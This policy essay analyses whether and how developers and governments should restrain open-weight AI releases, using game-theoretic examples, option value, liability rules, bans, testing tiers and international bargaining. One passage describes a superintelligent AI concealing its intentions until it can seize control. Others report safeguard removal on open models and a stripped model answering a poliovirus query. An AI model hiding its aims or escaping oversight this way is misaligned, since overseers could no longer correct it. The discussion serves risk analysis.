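Suppose a release has a true value of −1, and each developer estimates that value with an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If developers publish when their estimate is above zero, a single developer will publish wrongly 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%, even though none of them is greedy or biased. The average of the five estimates would usually be close to the true value, but whether the release happens depends only on the highest one.

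Developers also consider their own gains. If publishing brings each developer a private gain of 0.5 on the same scale, one developer wrongly publishes 31% of the time, and at least one of five does 84% of the time. Companies that would lose a lot by publishing, such as those that sell hosted access, hardly belong in the count, so N is smaller than the number of capable laboratories.

The 58% figure also depends on developers making errors independently. They read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often be wrong together. If all five always made the same error, a bad release would happen only 16% of the time. The true figure is presumably between the two.

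### When anyone can block a release

Bostrom and colleagues note that the opposite problem arises when any member of a group can block an action, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can. Suppose a release has a true value of +1 and needs the approval of five authorities. If each authority has a 16% chance of misjudging the release as harmful, at least one will block it 58% of the time.

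| Who decides | A release worth −1 goes ahead | A release worth +1 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 16% | 16% |
| Any of five can release | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any of five can block | 0.01% | 58% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 3% |

Developers can't veto one another's releases, so at present any one of them can release a model that the others think should be withheld. If a government tried to fix this by giving several agencies a veto, a single agency could block a release that the rest supported.

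A majority vote does much better than either, but the result depends on who votes. In the earlier release game with a benefit of 5, both developers gained from publishing while every bystander lost, so both developers would have voted to publish. Bostrom and colleagues consider extending the vote to everyone the action affects. They also give an example of specialists restraining themselves as a group: in 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until they met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines.

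A developer can also correct for the curse without consulting anyone, by requiring a higher estimate of a release's value before it publishes. In one version of the model, four agents do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 1. Under that rule, a release worth −1 goes ahead 9% of the time instead of 50%, and a release worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* models rational agents, who know that their choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' inaction would be evidence against acting. Suppose 15 such agents each have an impression that is right 75% of the time. In the equilibrium the post describes, an agent with a favourable impression acts only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, if the action is harmful, at least one of them still takes it 43% of the time. The figure would be 99% if they all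 followed their impressions, and 2% if they took a majority vote. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by each reasoning carefully, but talking to one another reduces it far more.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the consensus, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, have usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may favour such people, though successes may be easier to remember than failures. The objection works better against a general habit of conformity than against caution over weights. The post accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution, and a developer who wrongly releases weights can't undo the release.

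### The value of waiting

Wrongly withholding a model is easier to reverse than wrongly releasing one, because the developer can still publish it next year. Economists have long argued that this kind of asymmetry gives delay a value of its own. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, recounts Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's 1974 argument, which uses the example of a redwood forest that loggers want to clear. If the authorities don't yet know what the forest is worth, preserving it lets them choose later whether to fell it. Fisher later named three conditions for this extra value: the costs and benefits are uncertain, time will reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the choices is irreversible.

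Suppose a release has a 60% chance of being worth 4 and a 40% chance of being worth −5. Publishing today is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average, so a developer that has to choose today should publish. A developer that can first find out which case it is in will publish only in the good one, which is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average. Finding out first therefore adds 2, and each month of delay reduces that gain. If the reduction is 0.1 a month, waiting is better as long as the answer arrives in less than 20 months.

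In practice the answer will be less clear. If a test gives the right result 80% of the time in both cases, and the developer follows it, the release is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 5 = 1.52, which still justifies a delay of up to 11 months. If the test is right only 55% of the time, the value is 0.42, and the improvement is too small to justify even a week's delay.

Rivals also reduce the value of waiting. If there is a 50% chance that another developer publishes an equivalent model while the cautious developer waits, the cautious developer's choice matters only half the time, and the gain from waiting falls from 2 to 1. Waiting is most valuable for a developer well ahead of the others, or for a group of developers that wait together.

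A developer that delays a release also has to learn something from the delay. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, distinguishes waiting, which only keeps the choice open, from a limited pilot, which also teaches the company something. Hosting a model before publishing its weights is a kind of pilot. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing it, but that is little time to learn, and hosted use doesn't reveal what people will do once they can remove the safeguards.

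### Permanent losses from waiting

Irreversibility isn't always an argument for withholding weights. Sunstein (2006) warns in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that irreversible harms can lie on all sides of a problem and that regulation itself can cause them. Sunstein (2008) adds that waiting to learn makes sense only if people lose very little by waiting. For open weights, the obvious worry is that a small group gains lasting control of AI while everyone else waits.

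Suppose there is a 20% chance that this happens during the delay and causes a permanent loss of 12, and that publishing now would prevent it. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, which cancels the whole value of the better-informed release, so publishing at once, worth 0.4, becomes the better choice.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that publishing would prevent the loss. Open weights are a limited check on a group that has far more chips than its opponents. If publishing only lowered the chance of a takeover from 20% to 15%, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, and waiting would still be better by 1.4. With these numbers, immediate release is better only if it lowers that chance by more than about 17 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from publishing one model a few months earlier. If the loss were 120 instead of 12, the threshold would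 fall to about 1.7 points. But a supporter of restraint can also replace the −5 with a catastrophe, and the comparison then depends on two very small probabilities that nobody can measure.

Commey's baseline counts a permanent loss only when the weights are published. But a provider could suffer a break-in or fall under political control, so Commey also varied the permanent loss under controlled access. Controlled access ranked first in 25.8% of combinations when that loss was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7% when it was in the highest. The difference is about as large as the effect of how quickly adversaries find substitutes.

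### What a test at release can miss

Testing a model before release is the most direct way to learn whether it is dangerous, but testers can only use the methods available at the time. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. By February 2025, a public collection of about a thousand worked examples was enough to train such a model cheaply to reason at length before answering. Testers in July did not have that option. The new ability changed little, because DeepSeek had published R1, a strong reasoning model, in January. Without R1, a seven-month-old model might have become the best open reasoning model.

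*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for training that makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and "creation" for training that extends what it can do. Determined testers can look for abilities that training could elicit, but the abilities it could create depend partly on data and techniques that don't exist yet.

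Evidence on how much later training adds is indirect. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best scores that models reach after further training, given the computing power used in their initial training. These ceilings were fairly stable over time on four of six tests but kept rising in mathematics. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on hard mathematics problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. On a test that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%.

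Zhang and colleagues compared different models, not the same weights at different dates, and some of the improvement surely came from better initial training. Still, their results suggest that later techniques improve reasoning more than knowledge. If so, a test at release may predict a model's eventual hacking ability less reliably than its knowledge of pathogens. The test would predict both poorly if the developer had merely trained the model to keep its knowledge hidden, because a little further training can undo that.

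Better tools can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reports that small open models recovered much of the analysis of the software flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Claude Mythos Preview. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* disputes what this means. In its test, models found the flaw reliably only when given a precise description of how it worked. None found it reliably when given just the function that contained it, and none found it at all when given the whole file. Fort's company and Semgrep both work in software security and have products to sell. Their results are compatible, and together they suggest that a small model's hacking ability depends heavily on the system around it, which others can keep improving after the release.

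Developers try to allow for this, but mostly with present-day tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy of preparing its test model to reflect the tools "in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. To test gpt-oss before publishing it, OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as it could make it, but acknowledged in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the training data it used was limited in size and variety.

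Later techniques also make old models more useful to researchers and defenders, so they don't necessarily make a release worse on balance, but they do make its value more uncertain. A company that hosts a model can retest it each year and withdraw it if the results change. It can't withdraw weights it has published, so it has to leave a margin of safety before release, and nobody knows how large that margin should be.

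### Waiting for a first visible harm

In August 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed that people who worry about open weights should wait before they campaign for restrictions, whereas Arrow and Fisher's argument is for developers to wait before they publish. In his view, the public hates to prepare for a threat but readily reacts, even overreacts, once it has done some damage. He argues that a campaign for an early ban would use up a great deal of political goodwill and fail anyway, so it is worth fighting only if waiting for the first "foreshock" would be too late.

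This advice is about political tactics and doesn't depend on open weights being safe. Alexander thinks open weights probably won't last, and he would be shocked if defenders kept up with attackers. But he thinks the benefits of users owning their AI are large enough that supporters of openness deserve the chance to try.

The argument is most convincing for hacking. Criminals already hack people every day, so the damage would probably build up through many incidents, and governments would act long before the internet collapsed. An old model also becomes less dangerous as people fix the flaws it can find. But governments may well not react by restricting open weights. Britain's cybersecurity agency linked November's rise in attacks to cheap open models and to illegally resold access to hosted ones, so the public may not know which to blame. New rules may also miss open models for practical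 reasons. *AI #179 Part 2* observes that a proposed rule requiring developers to be able to shut their models down exempts open models because their developers can't do so.

Biological attack is a harder test. Alexander notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents is zero, and expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An attack that killed two people instead of one would be enough to make governments panic. But the median is a poor measure of this danger, because the fear is of one extreme case. Alexander thinks the best counterargument to his view is that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the point where AI doubles their effectiveness and the point where it multiplies it a thousandfold.

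Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If attempts happen at random, the chance of at least one during that period is:

| Average frequency of attempts | Effectiveness doubles every six months | Effectiveness doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 99% | 53% |
| One every five years | 59% | 14% |

Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. Both are plausible, but a release can't be undone, so a warning that comes before a massacre is still too late if someone has already published the dangerous weights. If the model behind a small attack could do far more harm with better tools or training, banning it after the attack would leave every copy in place. Waiting for a small attack as a warning is therefore much riskier for biology than for hacking.

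Alexander makes an exception for a superintelligent AI that tries to take control from people. Such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, so there might be no smaller disaster beforehand to warn people, and preparing for it could take years of research. He still doesn't think this justifies a campaign against open weights, because nobody knows how to make such an AI safe and the closed laboratories will face the danger first. If they solve the problem, their models will have about six months to warn people and prepare before open models catch up. He adds that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it as a frontier laboratory would.

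This works only if the closed laboratories succeed and share what they learn early enough for six months to be sufficient. Six months is short for a problem that Alexander says may need years, although the research can begin now without any restriction on open models. Solving the problem for closed models would not make open ones safe, because a developer could leave the solution out or a user could remove it with further training. The safe models would then have to prevent the unsafe ones from doing harm for as long as anyone kept a copy.

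## How the benefits change the case for enforcement

When developers won't hold back on their own, a government can fine them for publishing, which reduces what they gain from it. In the two-developer game, a publisher gains 2 for itself, and the release brings each developer and each bystander a harm of 6 and a benefit of b. Whether a fine leaves the public better off depends on b, which officials may know no better than the developers do.

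### Fines and subsidies

When b is 5 and there is no fine, both developers publish and gain 1 each, while every bystander loses 1. With a fine of f, a developer that publishes gets 1 − f. If f is above 1, this is less than the 0 it would get if neither published, so mutual restraint becomes stable. But both may still publish if each expects the other to, because a developer that withholds while its rival publishes gets −1. If f is above 2, publishing is worse than that too, so mutual restraint is the only outcome.

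When b is 3, the developers can hold back without a fine if they trust each other enough. A fine lowers the trust they need, and nobody pays it if they all hold back. A fine of 1 cuts the required probability that all of a developer's rivals hold back from 2/(6 − 3) = 2/3 to (2 − 1)/(6 − 3) = 1/3. With five independent rivals, each has to be about 80% likely to hold back, instead of 92%.

When b is 7, a release leaves everyone better off, and a large enough fine prevents it.

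| Fine | b = 3 | b = 5 | b = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both withhold or both release | Both release | Both release |
| 1.5 | Both withhold or both release | Both withhold or both release | Both release |
| 2.5 | Both withhold | Both withhold | One releases while the other waits |
| 4 | Both withhold | Both withhold | Both withhold |

An official who believes that b is 5 might set the fine at 4 to leave a margin for error. If b is really 7, that fine leaves each bystander worse off by 1 and each developer worse off by 3. A fine of 2.5 would do less damage, because one developer would still gain by publishing, though each would prefer the other to do it.

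The fine of 2.5 separates good releases from bad ones only because developers in this game share the benefit and harm equally with everyone else. A real company gets only a tiny part of the benefit or harm, so it will compare the fine with its own profit and respond in much the same way to both kinds of release. The rule itself therefore has to penalize only the bad releases.

If publishing costs a developer 2 and b is 7, the remedy is a subsidy. A lone publisher would end up with −1, so a payment of slightly more than 1 is enough to get one model released. If the government offered more than 2 to every publisher, both developers would publish, and it would pay twice for a benefit that one release provides. A prize for the first adequate release would avoid this.

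### Strict liability and due care

Courts could also make developers pay for harm after it happens. Varian compares two legal rules. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court's standard of due care.

Parties B and C from the city-wall example show why the choice matters when the smallest effort determines the outcome. Their unit costs are 0.2 and 0.5. Left to themselves, they can reach a 50% chance of success at best, but 65% would be best for the pair. If the law makes C compensate B in full whenever the defence fails, C wants a 75% chance. But B gets its full benefit of 1 whether or not the city falls, so it stops building, and the gap it leaves makes C's work useless. If each has to compensate the other, the payments cancel out and they are back at 50%.

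Now suppose the court sets due care at the effort that gives a 65% chance. If B meets the standard, C can meet it too and come out 0.13 ahead. If C falls short, it owes B compensation whenever the defence fails, and loses at least 0.22 on average. C therefore meets the standard, and B does so for similar reasons. Varian concludes that strict liability is not enough in general for a weakest-link problem, and that a negligence rule is needed to get the best effort from everyone. A legal standard also helps because each party then knows what to expect from the others.

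With AI, most compensation would go to victims such as hospitals instead of rival developers. Hospitals that are sure of compensation could therefore be slow to patch their systems, which is the same problem as with B's behaviour.

Another fault of strict liability is that it can deter releases that do more good than harm. Suppose 100 bystanders each suffer a harm of 6 and receive a benefit of 7. A developer that has to pay for all the harm owes 600, but can't charge anyone for the 700 in benefits. It therefore withholds the model, even though the bystanders would have gained 100 overall. Strict liability can also deter too little. A start-up worth $1 billion can't pay for a disaster that costs $100 billion, so the other $99 billion won't influence its decision.

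To release a model with due care, a developer would first have to test the version that attackers will actually have. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes how Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The article notes that removing the safeguards from some open models takes only minutes, but it argues that governments should still test these models, partly because users can strip safeguards from closed models too. This argument is incomplete because the provider of a closed model can still cut off a user. It would be better to test the open model with its safeguards removed and with some further training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

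The developer would then have to compare the result with what people can already download. If the model adds a serious new danger, the proper response depends on the field. For software flaws, giving defenders the model a few months early may be enough. For pathogens, the developer would have to remove the dangerous knowledge or withhold the weights. The developer would also have to keep records that a court could check.

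A developer that did all this would owe nothing if someone invented a technique two years later that made the model dangerous. Any victims would go uncompensated unless the government paid them. But the developer would have no reason to withhold every useful model just because it couldn't predict the future.

### What a ban would restrict

In July 2026, the measures under discussion in Washington were much blunter than a standard of due care. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* mentions trade block-lists, security warnings and a possible executive order aimed at open models. According to SiliconANGLE, placing a Chinese developer on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, would in effect have barred American companies from using its models without a licence. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed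 certain to list some Chinese companies. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, instead describes a mixture of technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American open models.

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. The answers depend on which activity the government bans.

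- **Publishing:** the ban reaches developers under the government's control, but not those in other countries.
- **Hosting:** cloud companies are few and easy to find, so this is the easiest ban to enforce. People with their own hardware escape it.
- **Downloading:** officials would have to block every copy on every file-sharing site.
- **Business use:** companies with lawyers and auditors would comply, and criminals would not.

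A ban by country of origin also has to define origin. If an American company retrains Alibaba's Qwen and sells the result under its own name, officials must decide whether the product is Chinese, and they would face the same question for every other model derived from Qwen. A ban's effect on a country's sovereignty depends on which other models the country can use. The United States could replace Chinese models with its own, but a country without a frontier laboratory would become more dependent on American companies.

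The more basic problem with banning American businesses from using Chinese models, as Anthropic pointed out in July, is that the ban mostly stops people who wouldn't misuse them. Suppose lawful American users account for 2 of the total benefit of 7 in the game. The ban cuts the benefit to 5 and leaves the harm at 6, so a release that was beneficial on balance becomes harmful.

Supporters could reply that a ban lowers the developer's reward for publishing. Moonshot's licence entitles it to a share of some hosts' income, and under a ban it would lose the American part of that share. If the loss were large enough, a developer might stop releasing weights. Governments also have reasons to avoid using a foreign model for secret work that a business such as a bakery doesn't have. The first argument supports trade pressure before a release and the second supports limits on government purchases,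 but neither requires a general ban.

The Atlantic Council also opposes a categorical ban, which it thinks could weaken American competition, and would rather "regulate conduct, not code". Punishing harmful acts works on people who fear prison and can be found by the police. It does much less to stop a foreign spy agency, or someone willing to die in an epidemic they started.

### Tests, tiers, chips and distillation

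Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for open and closed models that would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. The company welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, likewise wants mandatory safety tests for Chinese models on the same terms as any others. Because a testing rule depends on what a model can do, it could stop a dangerous American release that a ban by nationality would allow, and allow a harmless Chinese release that the ban would stop.

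A test can have more than two outcomes. *Beyond the Binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a tiered system in which a weak model might be free to download, a stronger one available only to verified users, and a dangerous one available only through its developer's servers. This fits the game better than a single fine because b and h vary between models, but it also gives officials more decisions to make and developers more boundaries to dispute. Özcan and colleagues, writing for the same think tank, expect such a system to take time, with voluntary practices and binding laws developing together.

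Anthropic's other two proposals apply earlier, when a developer is still building its model. Chip controls make it harder for Chinese companies to train frontier models, and Amodei argues that the controls also slow the development of dangerous models beyond the reach of US law. Rules against large-scale distillation would stop companies from copying closed models cheaply. According to Zhou, Anthropic has begun using technical defenses, including a function that stops users from editing conversation history to extract the model's reasoning.

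If these measures work, open models will fall further behind closed ones. Defenders with access to the best closed models will have longer to prepare, but open weights will be a weaker check on closed companies.

Chip controls reduce the number of powerful Chinese models, but they may also encourage the open-weight releases that worry people. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve all their users while also training new models. A company that can't host its model for everyone gives up less by releasing the weights and letting other companies host it.

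| Proposal | What it restricts | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on American firms using Chinese models | Lawful use in the United States | Misuse, and use in other countries |
| Mandatory testing | Release of capable models that fail | Less capable models, and developers out of reach |
| Tiered release | The degree of openness, according to risk | Free release of low-risk models |
| Chip controls | Training of powerful models abroad | Publication of models already trained |
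| Distillation rules | Large-scale copying of closed models | Models that developers train independently |

### The European exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act already exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from certain disclosure and documentation duties. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) calls this a notable exception among regulatory frameworks, many of which do not yet distinguish open models from closed ones. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, a category that depends partly on the computing power used to train them.

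Not every downloadable model counts as open source under the Act either. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues explain in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) that a provider loses the exemption if it makes money from the model. Kimi K3 might therefore not qualify, because its licence requires large hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot.

Qiu and colleagues model how such rules affect developers. A regulator sets how open a model must be to count as open source, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a penalty for models that fall short. The penalty represents the cost of complying with the duties from which open models are exempt. The developer chooses how open to make its model, and a second company then adapts it to a particular use. The two companies bargain over how to split the revenue.

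Opening the model costs the developer part of its revenue and the expense of preparing the release. In return, the developer gains reputation and saves on hosting. It meets a threshold of θ only if the penalty is above

θ × [(δ − ε − c)α₁ + α₀].

Here α₀ is the model's performance before the second company adapts it, and α₁ is its performance afterwards. The developer's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, its gain in reputation is ε and its hosting cost is c. Suppose δ is 0.5, ε is 0.15, c is 0.01 and adaptation adds nothing to performance. To make the developer half open (θ = 0.5), the penalty has to be above 0.67 for a model whose performance is 1 and above 3.35 for one whose performance is 5.

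The main result is that a model's initial performance determines whether changing the penalty or the threshold will alter the developer's choice. If the model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both the developer and the company that adapts the model, because the adapter improves it and there is more revenue to share. If the model is strong, the rule can at most move money from the developer to the adapter. When the penalty is too low for the threshold, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, so both companies lose without the model becoming more open. When the penalty and threshold are both too high, the developer withdraws the model.

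This analysis assumes that more openness is generally good, though Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator must also consider safety. In the release game, an exemption works as a subsidy for publishing. Suppose b is 3 and the exemption is worth 1 to a publisher. The publisher's private gain rises from 2 to 3, and the trust that restraint requires rises from 2/3 to 3/3, or certainty. An exemption meant to reward good releases can therefore undo restraint on bad ones unless it excludes dangerous models.

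The Act's exclusion for systemic risk is meant to do this, but computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, especially when developers can distil a large model into a small one. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) identifies significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice handle open-weight models. One difficulty is that a law can place duties on the original provider, but other people control the copies after release.

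### A developer beyond the government's reach

National rules also don't cover foreign developers. Suppose b is 5 and the government fines A more than 2 for publishing, but can't fine B. A withholds its model and B publishes. The fine prevents no harm, because every bystander still loses 1, and A gets −1 instead of the 1 it would have had if both had published.

The result is different when b is 3. B knows that the law will make A hold back, and B would get −1 by publishing alone, so B also holds back. Enforcement in one country can produce restraint in another if the foreign developer would rather that nobody published and would publish only because it didn't trust the other developer to hold back. It fails if the foreign developer would publish even if the other held back, as B would in this game when b is above 4. Several developers beyond the government's reach would still have to trust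 one another to hold back.

A government can influence foreign developers by making tests a condition of access to its market. If B would lose 1.5 without its American customers, the threat works like a fine of 1.5. When b is 5, the threat makes mutual restraint stable, though not certain. But it is useful only before the release. If B publishes anyway, carrying out the threat stops law-abiding American companies from using the model while criminals still download it, which is the same problem a ban has. B's own government could also offset the threat by paying B 1.5.

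Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. American law offers little control over the weights themselves. According to Cheung and Wang, a January 2025 US rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but not published weights. The government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect and has not replaced it. The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos concerned access to hosted models, so it did not fill this gap.

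### What China would want in return

Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so Beijing would have to agree to it. Beijing can enforce such a rule because, as Webster points out, it can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

They also have a lot to lose by stopping. Open releases have put Chinese technology into products around the world, helped start-ups attract money and staff, and undercut American companies' prices. Cheung and Wang also point to diplomatic gains. In July, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and access to Chinese models is its main attraction. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese legal scholar, expects countries that adopt the models to accept the technical standards that come with them.

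Chinese developers may see little danger at home from publishing their best models. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that doing so changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to use the models at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has that power, already has better models.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release brings China 3 in income and influence and 1 in harm, for a net gain of 2. Other countries lose 5 in total after counting their benefits. China has no reason to sign an agreement that stops the release without compensation. It would accept a payment above 2, and the others would gain by paying anything below 5. If that loss is spread evenly over ten countries, each loses only 0.5, so at least five must share the payment for all the contributors to come out ahead. Each would prefer to let the others pay. If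 the other countries lost only 1 in total, no payment would be acceptable to both sides, but stopping the release would also be a mistake, because China would gain more than the others lost.

Other countries could offer China access to chips instead of money in exchange for restraint. China is short of chips, and its companies would have less need to publish their weights if they had more. But Anthropic wants to deny China this access. A chip deal could reduce the risk of misuse while helping an authoritarian government build more powerful models. Threats such as sanctions avoid that problem, but they harm the countries that impose them and invite retaliation.

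An agreement is easier to reach where China would also suffer. If the harm to China in the example rose from 1 to 5, China would lose a net 2 by allowing the release and would need no payment to stop it. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible for this reason. Webster thinks a demonstration of AI helping to create a dangerous pathogen could change minds in Beijing. So could a model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos, if it put Chinese systems at risk or if the world blamed China for a disaster.

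Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to clamp down, because officials are confident in their internet surveillance. He also expects them to feel they have time, because the Americans have stronger models and will probably meet any new danger first. Even after an incident, Beijing might require safeguards or remove dangerous knowledge from training data instead of stopping releases.

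China has since started to build the means of enforcement for its own purposes. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a commerce ministry notice dated 16 October, proposed export controls and, with immediate effect, required companies to register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad or licensing them for use there.

Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered models for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Yicai's *MINIMAX* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers models it has yet to release. Registration does not require a safety test, but it gives officials advance notice, and they could later require companies to get permission. A permission requirement would make an international agreement easier to carry out, but it would also let Beijing stop releases for reasons unrelated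 to safety.

### The enforcer's power

That concern applies to any government. An official who can block dangerous models can also block embarrassing ones, or favour companies that cooperate in other ways. If a rule stops a model from being published, the state may still use it while the public can't. For people who value open weights as a check on power, enforcement therefore does harm in two ways, because it weakens that check and increases the state's power.

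The American system shows how this can happen without a formal ban. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's framework for AI models as de facto licensing. As of 13 October, the government had not published the framework, and anyone who hadn't seen it would struggle to challenge a decision made under it. It was also unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

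Companies can also shape enforcement to benefit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. They can support rules that cost rivals a larger share of their revenue. If testing a model costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while one with $20 million spends a quarter. Companies can also help write the test. Governments need advice from closed laboratories, which know the most about frontier models, but these laboratories gain whenever an open competitor fails. All three of Anthropic's proposals could slow its competitors. That is a reason for someone else to set the thresholds and for the government to pay for small companies' tests, even if the proposals are right.

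Brookings' *Why Open Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* goes further and calls policies that slow the growth of American open models the greatest single potential threat to US leadership in AI. That might be true of a broad ban, but it is much less plausible for a test that only the most capable models must take and most of them pass.

### When enforcement is worth its cost

Enforcement is worth having if

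r × (harm avoided − benefits given up) > cost of enforcement,

where r is the share of blocked releases for which no equivalent appears elsewhere. The cost includes inspectors and paperwork, but also favours to incumbents and the chance that someone abuses the new powers.

Suppose developers plan ten releases. Two would leave the public worse off by 20 units each, and eight would leave it better off by 3 units each. One government bans all ten. Another uses a narrow test that stops 80% of the harmful releases and 10% of the good ones. Enforcing the ban does 10 units of expected harm, 9 of which come from a 1% chance that its broad powers lead to a political disaster that does 900 units of harm. Enforcing the test does 3 units of harm.

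| | Ban on all ten | Narrow test |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | 40 | 32 |
| Benefits given up | 24 | 2.4 |
| Cost of enforcement | 10 | 3 |
| Net value if nobody else publishes equivalents (r = 1) | 6 | 26.6 |
| Net value if half have equivalents elsewhere (r = 0.5) | −2 | 11.8 |

The ban is worthwhile only if r is above 62.5%, whereas the test is worthwhile if r is above about 10%. Much of this advantage comes from the test's assumed accuracy, and real tests can miss abilities that appear only with later training. But a less accurate test could still do better than a rule that treats all releases the same.

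Supporters of testing can therefore answer the worry about power by keeping the rule narrow. It could cover only the most capable models and only a few dangers, such as help with pandemic pathogens. The law could set public thresholds, treat a model as approved if officials don't respond by a deadline, and require officials to prove their case in court. The state would then have no general authority to decide which models people may use.

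The US Supreme Court imposed similar limits on film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), holding that a state film board had to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a judge. Whether publishing weights counts as speech is unsettled, but Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

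Such a rule could even reduce the government's power in practice. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would have made it harder to issue an order like the one Anthropic received in June.

Officials would still have some discretion. They can't publish every question in a test about biological weapons, because the questions could help an attacker, so outsiders would have to trust the testers to some extent. Thresholds that start narrow can also expand after a frightening incident. An expiry date would force legislators to vote on the rule again, and having several independent bodies run the tests would make it harder for one agency or company to control the results. These protections are easier to design for biology, where the forbidden abilities are fairly specific, than for hacking, where finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it.
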